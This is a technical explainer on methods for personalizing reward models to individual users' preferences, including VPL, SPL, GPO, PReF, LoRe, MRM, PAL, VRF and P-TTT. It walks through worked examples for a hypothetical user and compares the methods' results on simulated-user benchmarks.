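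SynthesizeMe selects its examples by past usefulness. Its filter keeps only comparisons that the model predicted correctly, so it can remove exceptions to a person's usual preferences. If the persona says that Mara likes brief answers, the model wrongly predicts that she prefers the short answer about orchids, and the filter drops that comparison. The examples could then lose the same detail as the summary they accompany.

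### Complete information and repeated work

The argument for raw examples is that they lose no information. A summary or user vector is computed from the comparisons, so it can't contain anything about the user that the comparisons don't. Whoever writes the summary also has to guess which details will matter later. If the prompt contains the full history, it still includes the orchid when Mara asks about roses, even if nobody thought the orchid important before. This argument applies only when the whole history fits, because a rule for selecting comparisons can drop details just as a summarizer can.

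A model given Mara's raw comparisons has the information but may not use it, because on every call it has to work out again what her choices have in common while also judging the new response. It might attribute her choices to brevity on one call and to sourcing on the next. Writing a summary requires working this out only once, and a service can store and reuse the summary.

FSPO's description step supports the reply. The description comes from the same eight comparisons that remain in the prompt, so it adds no new evidence about the user. Yet the win rate on general questions rose by 7.7 points. Part of the gain may come from extra training on true personas or the extra computation of writing the description. Even so, the model had not been getting everything it could from the examples alone.

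How much the examples help probably depends on the model's size. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, giving a frozen judge examples without a persona improved accuracy by 0.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter model, 2.1 points with an 8-billion one and 3.4 points with a 70-billion one. Wang and colleagues' reward models, which made little use of the labels, had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

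## Learned user vectors

A program can compute a user vector once, like a written summary, and reuse it for every new response. There are two main ways to compute the vector. Variational preference learning and its successors use a neural network called an encoder, while reward factorization fits one person's weights on scoring functions that all users share. An encoder needs only one pass over a new user's history, but the reward model may learn to score responses without using the encoder's output. This is less likely with reward factorization because every score depends on the weights, though they can only represent tastes that the shared functions already cover.

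### How VPL infers a vector

Poddar and colleagues adapted variational preference learning (VPL) from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the data from them. VPL compresses a user's comparisons in a similar way, but uses the numbers to predict choices. For Mara it would work like this:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
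2. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response into one vector.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much each comparison should count, merges Mara's four vectors. The encoder then outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in z.
4. The program draws z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
5. Another small network receives z and the embedding of a new response, and returns the score r(response, z).

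Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ log P(A over B | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | history) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first part, the prediction term, rises when the scores give a high probability to the choices people made. The second part is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q, the distribution from step 3, is from N(0, I), the standard normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every number. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

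For a single number in z, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the divergence is 0 and the number contains no information about the user. A mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 place the user more definitely and raise the divergence to 0.82.

Without the penalty and the random draw, the encoder could assign each training user an isolated point, which would be little more useful than an account number. The penalty pulls users' vectors toward the same region, and the random draw trains the reward model to give sensible scores for the values around each mean. Bose and colleagues give this as the reason VPL can produce meaningful scores for people who weren't in its training data. A new user's vector is likely to fall in a region where the reward model was trained.

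The histories must also vary. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to repeat each training comparison with four or eight different histories from the same user. FSPO redraws its histories for much the same reason.

VPL has another problem when developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, so one user's scores might differ by 50 points where another's differ by 1, and the first user would dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the average probability that the response would beat other responses in the data, which is between 0 and 1 for every user.

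### When the reward model ignores the vector

After reading a user's history, the encoder outputs a distribution called an approximate posterior. In posterior collapse, this distribution becomes nearly the same for every user, usually the standard normal distribution. The vector then contains only noise, so the reward model stops using it and becomes an unpersonalized baseline. Collapse is easy to miss because the model still predicts the choices on which most people agree.

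Researchers had long known about collapse in variational autoencoders. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported it in VPL and suspected two causes. First, people's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is unreliable and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model also reads the full prompt and response, so it may be able to predict many choices without information about who made them.

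To check whether the vector mattered, Kim and Kim replaced it with random noise. In collapsed runs, the predictions barely changed. They also counted active units, the numbers in the vector whose mean varies noticeably between histories. When each simulated user judged responses by one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, VPL had no active units. The result was the same with two sizes of Llama model and three values of β.

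The vectors more likely collapse because the reward model stops using them early in training than because β, the weight on the penalty, is too large. Once the reward model ignores the vector, the choices give the encoder no reason to distinguish between users, and even a weak penalty eventually pulls its output to the standard distribution. This fits what Kim and Kim observed in a collapsing run, where the means and variances varied at first and then drifted to 0 and 1. In their tests with only two types of user, lowering β did not help. VPL had about 90% active units with both models at the middle value of β, 3 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the smallest. The penalties were also so small that they could hardly outweigh a real gain in accuracy. If each number in a 512-number vector added 0.82 before weighting by β, the whole penalty at the middle value would be about 0.001, compared with a loss of 0.69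 for a coin-toss prediction.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports that VPL also collapsed in simulated control tasks, particularly long ones with many possible states, so the problem isn't specific to language. It doesn't happen every time, though. Poddar and colleagues' own encoder separated two types of simulated user into visible clusters.

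### Training on a user with the opposite tastes

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL), Kim and Kim's remedy, starts from a test of whether the encoder uses Mara's choices. The test swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison in her history, creating the history of an imaginary person who always disagrees with her. If the encoder outputs the same distribution for both histories, it has ignored her choices.

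In a test with simulated pet lovers, a 3-billion-parameter model passed. Swapping the choices reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance about the same, so a mean of (0.8, −0.3) would become roughly (−0.8, 0.3). An 8-billion-parameter model failed, with the mean and variance both unchanged. SPL trains the encoder to behave like the model that passed, by adding a guidance loss:

L_guide = ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

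Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η balances the two parts of the loss. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine part of the loss is therefore 1 for identical means and 0 for opposite means, and the variance part is 0 if ℓ stays the same. An encoder that ignores the choices can no longer avoid a loss.

SPL also changes the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution has a single peak, which may suit a population with several distinct tastes badly. SPL passes the vector through a flow, a series of steps that each stretch and shift it, and this can produce several peaks. An ordinary flow could destroy the mirror symmetry between Mara and anti-Mara, so Kim and Kim split the extra information c that the encoder supplies to it:

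c_d = ½(c − c_swap), c_s = ½(c + c_swap)

Suppose c is (3, 1) for Mara and (−1, 1) for anti-Mara. Then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Swapping the two people changes the sign of c_d but leaves c_s the same. The flow uses only c_d to determine how far to shift the vector, because the shift should reverse for someone with opposite tastes. It uses only c_s to determine how much to stretch the vector, because the stretch should not reverse.

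Neither change forces the reward model to use the encoder's user vector. SPL's third component addresses this by using the vector to modify the embedding of the new response, strongly when the user's preference is clear and weakly when it is uncertain.

In Kim and Kim's tests with two or four types of user, SPL kept between 70% and 97% of its units active. This rules out total collapse, but active units aren't necessarily useful. With two types of user, VPL kept 90% of its units active, but its accuracy was only about 0.1 points above the unpersonalized baseline. Its units varied between histories but gave the reward model little information about the users.

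### Embedded examples in context

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover published in 2024, lies between user vectors and in-context examples. Like VPL, it turns earlier examples into embeddings, but it keeps them as separate items in the context of a small transformer instead of merging them into a single vector. The transformer then uses them to predict preferences for new responses. Researchers therefore classify GPO differently. Poddar and colleagues describe it as in-context learning from a few samples, while Wang and colleagues group it with VPL and SPL as a method based on embeddings.

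For Mara, GPO would replace a 300-word answer with one list of numbers, so her history would take up far less space than in a prompt. The orchid comparison would stay separate from the other three, and the transformer could give it more weight for a question about roses. Any detail missing from an embedding would be lost. GPO was designed to predict how groups choose among fixed answers to a question. To use it for Mara, a developer has to treat her as a group of one and extend the method to long responses.

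### Learning the shared reward functions

Reward factorization uses the weighted sum that gave Mara her vector of (0.55, 0.55). It therefore assumes that people differ mainly in how much they care about the same few things. User u's reward is usually written r_u = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a base reward function that scores a response to a prompt, and each λ is the weight that user u gives it. Mara's base functions were brevity and sourcing, but in practice the program has to learn the functions and everyone's weights together.

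In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) treat users' choices between responses as a table. Their method, PReF, gives each user a row and each pair of responses a column, and enters 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Most cells are empty. If a few base functions explain everyone's tastes, the rows can't vary freely. Two people who weight those functions similarly will have similar rows, so one person's choices help fill the gaps in the other's. Film recommendation services have long used the same principle.

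The learning is unstable if it starts from random numbers, because the best weights depend on the functions and vice versa. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore first use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table, to get rough initial values for both. They then train a neural network to compute the base functions from the text, adjusting the functions and the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

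Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the functions uniquely. Doubling φ₁ and halving everyone's λ₁ leaves the scores unchanged. The program can also mix the functions, for example by replacing brevity and sourcing with their sum and their difference, and adjust the weights to compensate. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large user weights to keep the numbers at a reasonable size, but this doesn't give the functions a meaning.

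PReF is also designed for data in which several people judge the same prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so two visitors would rarely judge the same prompt.

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, learns the functions directly from the text, without the decomposition. In its simplest version, developers take an existing reward model and replace the final layer, which outputs one score, with a layer that outputs several. They freeze the rest of the model and train the new layer together with the weights of all the training users. The training objective averages the error within each user before adding up these averages, so someone with 500 comparisons counts no more than someone with 50.

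### Fitting a new user's weights

Once the base functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, because the inputs are known and the outcome is a choice between two options. Unlike training the base functions, this problem has a single best solution.

Suppose that the two base functions do measure brevity and sourcing, and that the program has Mara's choices about coffee and colds plus a new one, in which she preferred a long answer with a source to a short one without. The differences below are the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's:

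| Comparison | Difference in brevity | Difference in sourcing | Probability of her choice at the start | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | +1 | +1 | 50% | 69% |
| Colds | +1 | +1 | 50% | 69% |
| New comparison | −1 | +1 | 50% | 60% |

Both weights start at 0, so all the responses score 0 and every choice has a probability of 50%. The update multiplies each row's differences by the prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability of Mara's choice, and adds up the rows:

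0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 1.5)

With a step size of 0.4, the weights become (0.2, 0.6). The coffee answer Mara chose now leads by 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 69%, and the long, sourced answer in the new comparison leads by 0.4, which gives 60%. After one comparison that separates the two explanations, sourcing has three times the weight of brevity.

The next update repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. The coffee and cold comparisons now count for less, because their errors have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.31. The weight on sourcing would keep growing without a constraint, so PReF penalizes large weights here too. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the weights settle at about (0.22, 1.26), and the model predicts a 26% chance that Mara will pick a short, unsourced answer over a long, sourced one.

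LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the same choices give (0, 1) and almost the same prediction, 27%. But this constraint makes some users harder to represent. Under PReF, a user who chooses almost at random gets weights close to 0 and therefore predictions close to 50%. LoRe's weights can't all be close to 0, so it can represent such a user only through base functions that cancel each other out or hardly vary. PReF can also represent Anti-Mara by negating Mara's weights, while LoRe needs another base function that rewards long answers without sources. Kalra and colleagues' control method also uses positive weights that sum to 1, so they include every preference direction together with its opposite.

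Base functions can handle the orchid exception if training produces a suitable one. They read the prompt as well as the response, so one function could reward length only for practical instructions. Mara would need a positive weight on that function.

### A better place to start

With three comparisons and a few updates, the result depends heavily on the starting weights. Meta reward modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns where to start. Its training resembles FSPO's in that it splits each training user's comparisons into a history and a set of target pairs, but MRM uses the history to change the weights instead of placing it in a prompt:

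1. The program gives the user the shared starting weights, w₀.
2. It updates the weights a few times on the user's history, as in the regression above.
3. It measures the error of the adapted weights on the user's target pairs.
4. After doing this for a batch of users, it changes w₀ and the base functions so that the error in step 3 would have been smaller.

The program therefore chooses the w₀ that gives the best results after a few updates, which may differ from the weights that suit the average user best. Suppose that most people value both brevity and sourcing, and that training arrives at a w₀ of (0.5, 0.5). One update on Mara's three comparisons, again with a step size of 0.4, gives about (0.52, 0.92). Her weight on brevity is much higher than the 0.2 she would have if she had started from zero, because w₀ serves as an initial guess about a new user, which her choices then correct.

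An average over users can hide poor results for unusual ones. In step 4, MRM gives more influence to users whose error remains high after adaptation, so that w₀ and the base functions don't fit only the majority. This could help people with rare tastes, but it could also give more influence to people who choose inconsistently, whose error stays high whatever the starting point.

### Ideal points instead of more and less

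In a weighted sum, more of a feature with a positive weight always raises the score. If Mara has a positive weight on brevity, a 20-word answer beats a 100-word one, and a five-word answer beats both. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a different model, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to AI responses. A neural network places each response in a space, and the response's score is its squared distance from the user's ideal point, so a lower score is better.

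PAL learns a small number of prototypes from many users and describes each user's point as a mixture of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

In a simplified case where length is the only dimension, one prototype might be at 50 words and another at 350. If Mara is 80% the first and 20% the second, her ideal answer has 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 350 = 110 words. PAL would predict that she prefers a 100-word answer to either a 300-word or a 20-word one.

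The difference from a weighted sum is smaller than it looks. For two responses at positions a and b and a user at u, the advantage of a is

‖b − u‖² − ‖a − u‖² = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖² + 2u · (a − b)

The first two terms on the right are the same for every user, like the score of an unpersonalized baseline. The last term is a sum weighted by the coordinates of the user's point. A factorized model could produce the same preferences if its base functions included the squared distances.

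In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so Mara's point could lie near short answers for health questions and near long ones for gardening questions. This version uses an inner product instead of squared distance, and Bose and colleagues show that it is a special case of LoRe's formula.

### Weights that carry uncertainty

PReF and LoRe give Mara one set of weights whether she has made four choices or four hundred. Variational reward factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combines weights with an encoder like VPL's so that the weights reflect how much information the model has about the user.

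The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution, and VRF multiplies these together to get one distribution for the user. Distributions with lower variance count for more. If one comparison gives a distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and another gives one with mean 0 and variance 1, the result has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2.

Each base function also has a normal distribution in the same space, learned in training. VRF measures the Wasserstein distance between the user's distribution and each base function's, which here compares both the means and the standard deviations. Closer base functions get more weight, and the weights sum to 1. A new user needs only one pass through the encoder, with no regression.

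VRF then reduces the model's confidence when the heavily weighted base functions disagree. Suppose a user has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and response A leads by 3 on the first function but trails by 1 on the second. The weighted average lead is 2, which would normally give A a probability of 88%. The variance between the two functions is 3, so VRF divides the lead by √(1 + π × 3/8), or about 1.48, which lowers the probability to 79%. This division can't change which response is ahead. It affects pairwise accuracy only indirectly, by making uncertain cases count for less in training.

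The method handles scarce data more naturally than inconsistent choices. It multiplies the normal distributions for each comparison, which always reduces the variance, even when the comparisons contradict each other. Two comparisons with means of +2 and −2 and equal variances give a mean of 0 and half the variance, as if the model were more certain about the user. The contradiction can still affect the prediction in other ways. The encoder may learn to give ambiguous comparisons a high variance. A mean of 0 may also lie between several base functions, in which case the weights spread out and the probabilities move toward 50%.

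### Writing comparisons into the model

These methods all represent the user as a few numbers that a reward model takes as input or uses as weights. Preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), by Wang and colleagues, instead updates some of the reward model's internal weights for each user while the model is in use.

A language model consists of many layers, and each contains a step that multiplies a list of numbers k by a matrix W. In every sixth layer, P-TTT treats this matrix as a store for the user's preferences. The program runs the model on the chosen and the rejected response of each comparison separately and records k at the last token of each, where it reflects the whole response. It then updates the matrix:

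W_new = W_old + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

η is the step size. The vector v is the same for all users and comes from the final part of the reward model, the reward head, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score. It represents a direction associated with higher scores. The superscript ᵀ turns the difference into a row, so multiplying it by the column v gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The formula gives the update directly, and the program needs no backward pass through the model, which ordinary training requires.

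To score a new response, the model multiplies its k by the updated matrix. Compared with the original matrix, the output changes by

η v × [ (sum of all the differences k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new ]

The expression in brackets is a single number. If the new response is more like the ones the user chose than the ones they rejected, the number is positive and moves the output toward a higher score. If it is more like the rejected ones, the number is negative.

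If k had only two entries, brevity and sourcing, the differences in Mara's three comparisons from the regression example would sum to (1, 3). With η at 0.5, the value in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a short, unsourced answer with k = (1, 0) would get a push of 0.5 along v, and a long, sourced one with k = (0, 1) would get 1.5. The first regression update gave the same numbers, before the step size, because every prediction started at 50% and each comparison therefore had the same influence. In later updates, the regression gives less influence to choices it already predicts well. P-TTT always weights every comparison equally, so ten near-identical comparisons push about ten times as far as one.

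This method uses the chosen and rejected labels directly, whereas a model with comparisons in its prompt can fail to use them. Swapping all of Mara's choices reverses the sign of every difference. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, this exactly reverses the effect of her history on one new response's lead over another. The prediction changes only if that effect is larger than the lead the original model would have given. To make the model produce useful values of k, Wang and colleagues train it on many simulated users' target pairs, with the matrix updates already in place.

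P-TTT changes whole matrices in several layers, whereas VPL has to pass everything about the user through one short vector. P-TTT also differs from prompting because the user's comparisons are absent from the input when the model scores a new response. Putting them back changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in each of Wang and colleagues' three tests, so the updated matrices seem to hold most of what the model could use.

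This approach differs less from user vectors in the information it needs to store. Since v is the same for everyone, the summed differences determine the whole change to a matrix, and they form a single list as long as k. A service could store one such list for each updated layer and rebuild Mara's matrices from them. Her history would then be stored as a user vector, though one that is much longer than VPL's and acts inside the model's layers.

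## Tests on simulated users

Researchers who simulate users know exactly what each one prefers, so every wrong prediction is an error by the model rather than a change in the user's preferences. They can also train an oracle, a reward model that receives the user's true preferences as input, to measure how many choices a model predicts correctly when it doesn't have to infer those preferences. Several papers have used simulated users to compare summaries, raw examples and user vectors. Two of them use datasets with the same names but reach opposite conclusions about written summaries.

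### How researchers build the users

Pets, which Poddar and colleagues created, has the simplest users. The responses are statements about animals. Two users each rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits, and they agree on the best and worst animal but order the middle two differently. Nam and colleagues simplified this so that half the users prefer cats and half prefer dogs.

In the original version, the measured benefit of personalization depends heavily on the choice of target pairs. When Poddar and colleagues included all the pairs, an unpersonalized baseline built on GPT-2, a small language model, reached 94.9% and VPL reached 100%. When they kept only the pairs on which the two users disagree, the baseline fell to 63.3% and VPL stayed at 100%. The benefit of personalization grew from about 5 points to about 37, although the users had the same tastes in both tests.

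UltraFeedback-P uses a public collection of prompts and responses in which a language model rated each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The two-user version, P-2, has one type of user who always chooses the response rated higher for helpfulness and another who always chooses the one rated higher for honesty. P-4 adds a type for truthfulness and a type for instruction following. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the types agree or have no preference, because they don't help distinguish the types.

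PersonalLLM has more users, and their tastes are mixtures. Each user is a set of weights on ten existing reward models, and chooses the response with the higher weighted score:

score for user u = w₁R₁(response) + w₂R₂(response) + … + w₁₀R₁₀(response)

In Wang and colleagues' version, the training data comes from 100 users, and the test adds 20 new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* uses a setting called α to control how much the users differ, so two results on PersonalLLM may come from populations with very different amounts of disagreement. Reward factorization uses the same formula, so a factorized model with ten base functions could in principle reproduce each of these users exactly, which no one can guarantee for real people.

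### Trained summaries lead in the PLUS comparison

Nam and colleagues gave each method three earlier comparisons per user on Pets and two to four on UltraFeedback-P. These are the pairwise accuracies, in percent, with Qwen reward models of two sizes:

| Method | Pets, 0.5B | P-2, 0.5B | P-2, 3B | P-4, 0.5B | P-4, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 44.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 53.5 | 56.3 |
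| VPL (user vector) | 100 | 58.4 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| In-context examples | 100 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| Untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
| PLUS (trained summarizer) | 99.8 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Oracle | 100 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 73.1 |

The figures for the 0.5-billion-parameter models are averages over three runs, and those for the 3-billion ones come from single runs.

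Pets separates models that use the history from models that don't, but it is too easy a test to rank the personalized methods against each other. A later section covers a harder version with new animals, which separates those methods better.

On P-2 with the smaller model, only PLUS improved on the baseline by more than two points. It matched the oracle, which suggests that its summaries contained nearly everything the reward model could use about the user's type. Even so, both got about 31% of the pairs wrong. The oracle is told whether the user wants helpfulness or honesty, so most of these errors must occur because the model can't reliably identify which response got the higher rating, and better information about the user would not fix them.

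With the smaller model, PLUS closed about half the gap between the baseline and the oracle on P-4. Either the summaries lose information or the two to four comparisons don't identify the user's type, since different types can agree on some of the remaining pairs.

Nam and colleagues also trained larger in-context models, to test whether raw examples did badly only because the small models couldn't read a long history. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 61.8% on P-2 and 58.8% on P-4, only about two points higher on each test than a Qwen model one-fourteenth its size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 61.4% and 58.6%. Both larger models still scored below PLUS with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, although PLUS also needs its 3-billion-parameter summarizer.

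### A trained 3B summarizer against GPT-4o

The untrained summarizer added little, which could mean either that it was too weak or that nobody had taught it what to write. To find out, Nam and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o, a far stronger model, and trained a reward model on GPT-4o's summaries. They also tried the reverse, training the summarizer while leaving the reward model frozen:

| Summarizer | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
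|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen 3B | Trained 3B | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | Trained 3B | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Trained 3B | Frozen 3B | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| Trained 3B | Trained 3B | 69.9 | 62.5 |

On P-2, the reward model using GPT-4o's summaries scored ten points lower than the one using the trained summarizer, and barely above the unpersonalized baseline. The simulated users' preferences in P-2 depend only on helpfulness and honesty, and a strong model can write a sensible description of someone's choices without mentioning either. On P-4 the difference was under two points, so the advantage of training over a stronger summarizer is much less certain there.

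Nam and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the input that named the four qualities users care about, but only for PLUS and for in-context examples. This raised the accuracy of PLUS by about one point on each test and didn't help the in-context model. In the ablation, they did not give the sentence to GPT-4o, though this hint alone might have been enough for it to write useful summaries.

The run with the frozen reward model is harder to interpret. Its 42% accuracy on P-2 is worse than guessing, so the reward model probably couldn't judge the responses well whatever summary it was given, and its errors gave the summarizer little to learn from. The result supports training the reward model, but it doesn't show that the two models must be trained together. A frozen reward model that had already been trained to use summaries might have given the summarizer a good enough training signal.

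### The P-TTT comparison reverses the order

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison that includes PLUS among the rivals of their own method, P-TTT, which writes the user's comparisons into the reward model's weights. All methods used four earlier comparisons per user. With the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as in Nam and colleagues' tests, the accuracies were:

| Method | P-2 | P-4 | PersonalLLM |
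|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| In-context examples | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

PLUS is now close to guessing on P-2. The P-2 test has 832 target pairs, so a single run has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the order of the methods between 50% and 53% means little. MRM and P-TTT, which both update weights using the user's choices, are clearly ahead. When Wang and colleagues replaced the preference-based update in P-TTT with one designed for predicting the next word, accuracy on P-2 fell to 50.1%. This shows that the gain comes from using the choices and that changing the weights at test time isn't enough. MRM's lead is less stable. It disappears on P-4 with this model and returns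 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Since the two papers' baselines differ, it is more useful to compare the gains over each paper's own baseline, in percentage points:

| Method | P-2, Nam and colleagues | P-2, Wang and colleagues | P-4, Nam and colleagues | P-4, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| In-context examples | +1.5 | +3.5 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
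| PLUS | +11.3 | +1.9 | +8.6 | +0.5 |

The two teams disagree only about PLUS. Both found that VPL adds almost nothing and that raw examples add between 1.5 and 3.7 points.

### What could explain the clash

**The pairs differ.** The published numbers confirm only this explanation. If two types of user disagree about every pair and appear equally often, an unpersonalized model can't score above 50% on P-2. Wang and colleagues' baseline scores 49.9% and Poddar and colleagues' scores 49.8%. Nam and colleagues' baseline scores 58.1%, although they too describe removing the pairs on which all users agree. Either one type supplies more of their test, or the types don't conflict on some pairs, for example because both responses have the same honesty rating and only the type that values helpfulness has a preference. If the types are balanced, such pairs must make up at least 16% of the test, even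 if the baseline predicts all of them correctly.

Descriptions of P-4 also differ. Wang and colleagues describe four types of user, each following one quality. Nam and colleagues write that users value a subset of the four qualities, so one user may care about both helpfulness and honesty.

These differences mean the raw accuracies can't be compared, but they don't easily explain why PLUS lost its advantage. A test in which users disagree on every pair gives personalization more room to improve accuracy. It may also make PLUS harder to train, because the early summaries are vague and the choices contradict each other, so the reward model learns to score both responses alike. Every summary then earns about the same reward, which gives the summarizer little training signal. Including pairs that users agree on would let the reward model learn something first. This training problem could account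 for the P-2 result, but in Wang and colleagues' P-4 test the baseline did learn, reaching 58.4%, and PLUS still gained only half a point.

**Some histories come from a small pool of comparisons.** Wang and colleagues drew every history, in both training and testing, from the same 100 comparisons. Poddar and colleagues did the same with a pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for a Llama model, and likened the pool to a fixed survey for new users. Nam and colleagues sampled earlier conversations and don't mention a pool. When the pool is fixed, a model can memorize which answer a user who prefers honesty would choose for each question in it, without learning what makes an answer honest.

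This should help any method that connects the labels with the responses, and it may partly explain P-TTT's 75.4%. It can't explain why PLUS did worse, unless the pool also encourages memorizing answers. One hundred comparisons yield about 3.9 million different sets of four, so nearly every training item has its own set. A model could therefore memorize answers instead of inferring preferences, as Wang and colleagues' in-context model seems to have done. They don't report the training accuracy of PLUS, which would show whether it had the same problem.

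**The training sets are smaller.** Wang and colleagues trained on 7,516 examples for P-2 and 15,740 for P-4, while Nam and colleagues had 10,000 and 40,000. If size were the main cause, their results should differ much more on P-4, where Nam and colleagues had two and a half times as much data. But the gains from PLUS differ by similar amounts, 9.4 points on P-2 and 8.1 on P-4. A shortage of data may have contributed, but it doesn't explain this pattern well.

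Wang and colleagues, whose own method competes with PLUS, ran PLUS using its original authors' code and tuned each method according to its authors' guidelines. However, PLUS is easy to get wrong because its training can be unstable. They also don't state the size of the summarizer they used, and using one with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 3 billion would be a serious handicap. Without sample summaries or a learning curve from this run, nobody can tell whether PLUS failed on the task or never trained properly.

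The history of VPL shows that this problem is wider than one rivalry:

| | Poddar and colleagues | Nam and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline on P-2 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| VPL on P-2 | 74.8 | 58.4 | 50.2 |

VPL gained 25 points in its creators' tests and almost nothing in the two later papers. Bias is unlikely to explain Nam and colleagues' result, since two of VPL's creators, Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques, also co-wrote the PLUS paper. That team used the original code and tried several learning rates and batch sizes. The base models differ, as Poddar and colleagues used GPT-2, but their 7-billion-parameter Llama model did just as well, at 76.4%. Posterior collapse would account for the later results. If VPL works in one setup and collapses in another, it is a poor choice for developers.

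P-TTT's 75.4% is six points above Nam and colleagues' oracle, which used the same base model and was told the user's type. Inferring the type can't be better than knowing it, so either P-TTT's test was easier or the oracle needed more training. Nam and colleagues found that their oracles improved with more than one pass through the data, and P-TTT had three. An oracle trained on Wang and colleagues' data would help to explain the gap. The 69.4% for PLUS and the 75.4% for P-TTT each come from one team testing its own method, and no one has yet run both methods and an oracle on the same pairs.

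### Rankings change with the amount of disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They proposed none of the methods themselves, which removes one reason to doubt their results. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In this version of PersonalLLM, each of the eight simulated users is a single reward model rather than a mix of several. The third dataset, included here for contrast, contains five real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

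To measure disagreement, Dong and colleagues counted the pairs on which at least one user differed from the others, and the strongly disputed pairs, on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. The accuracies below, in percent, come from the largest training set for each dataset:

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100 | 87 | 49 |
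| Strongly disputed pairs | 98 | 16 | 27 |
| Unpersonalized baseline | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Three similar comparisons in the prompt | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| A separate reward model per user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| A learned vector per user ID | 86 | 88 | 68 |

The best method gained 37 points over the baseline on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries. The ranking of the other methods also changed between datasets. GPO was well above the baseline on PersonalLLM but no better than guessing on P-SOUPS, while VPL showed the opposite pattern. Training a separate model for each user gained 31 points on P-SOUPS but lost two on the Reddit data, where people agreed more and everyone's choices together predicted preferences better than each person's alone. Someone who tested only on P-SOUPS would have rejected GPO and recommended separate models for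 everyone.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a dataset's properties predict the gain from personalization. Three datasets are limited evidence for this, and the Reddit data showed a smaller gain than PersonalLLM despite having more strongly disputed pairs. Real annotators are also less consistent than reward models, which could shrink the gain even if people disagree just as much.

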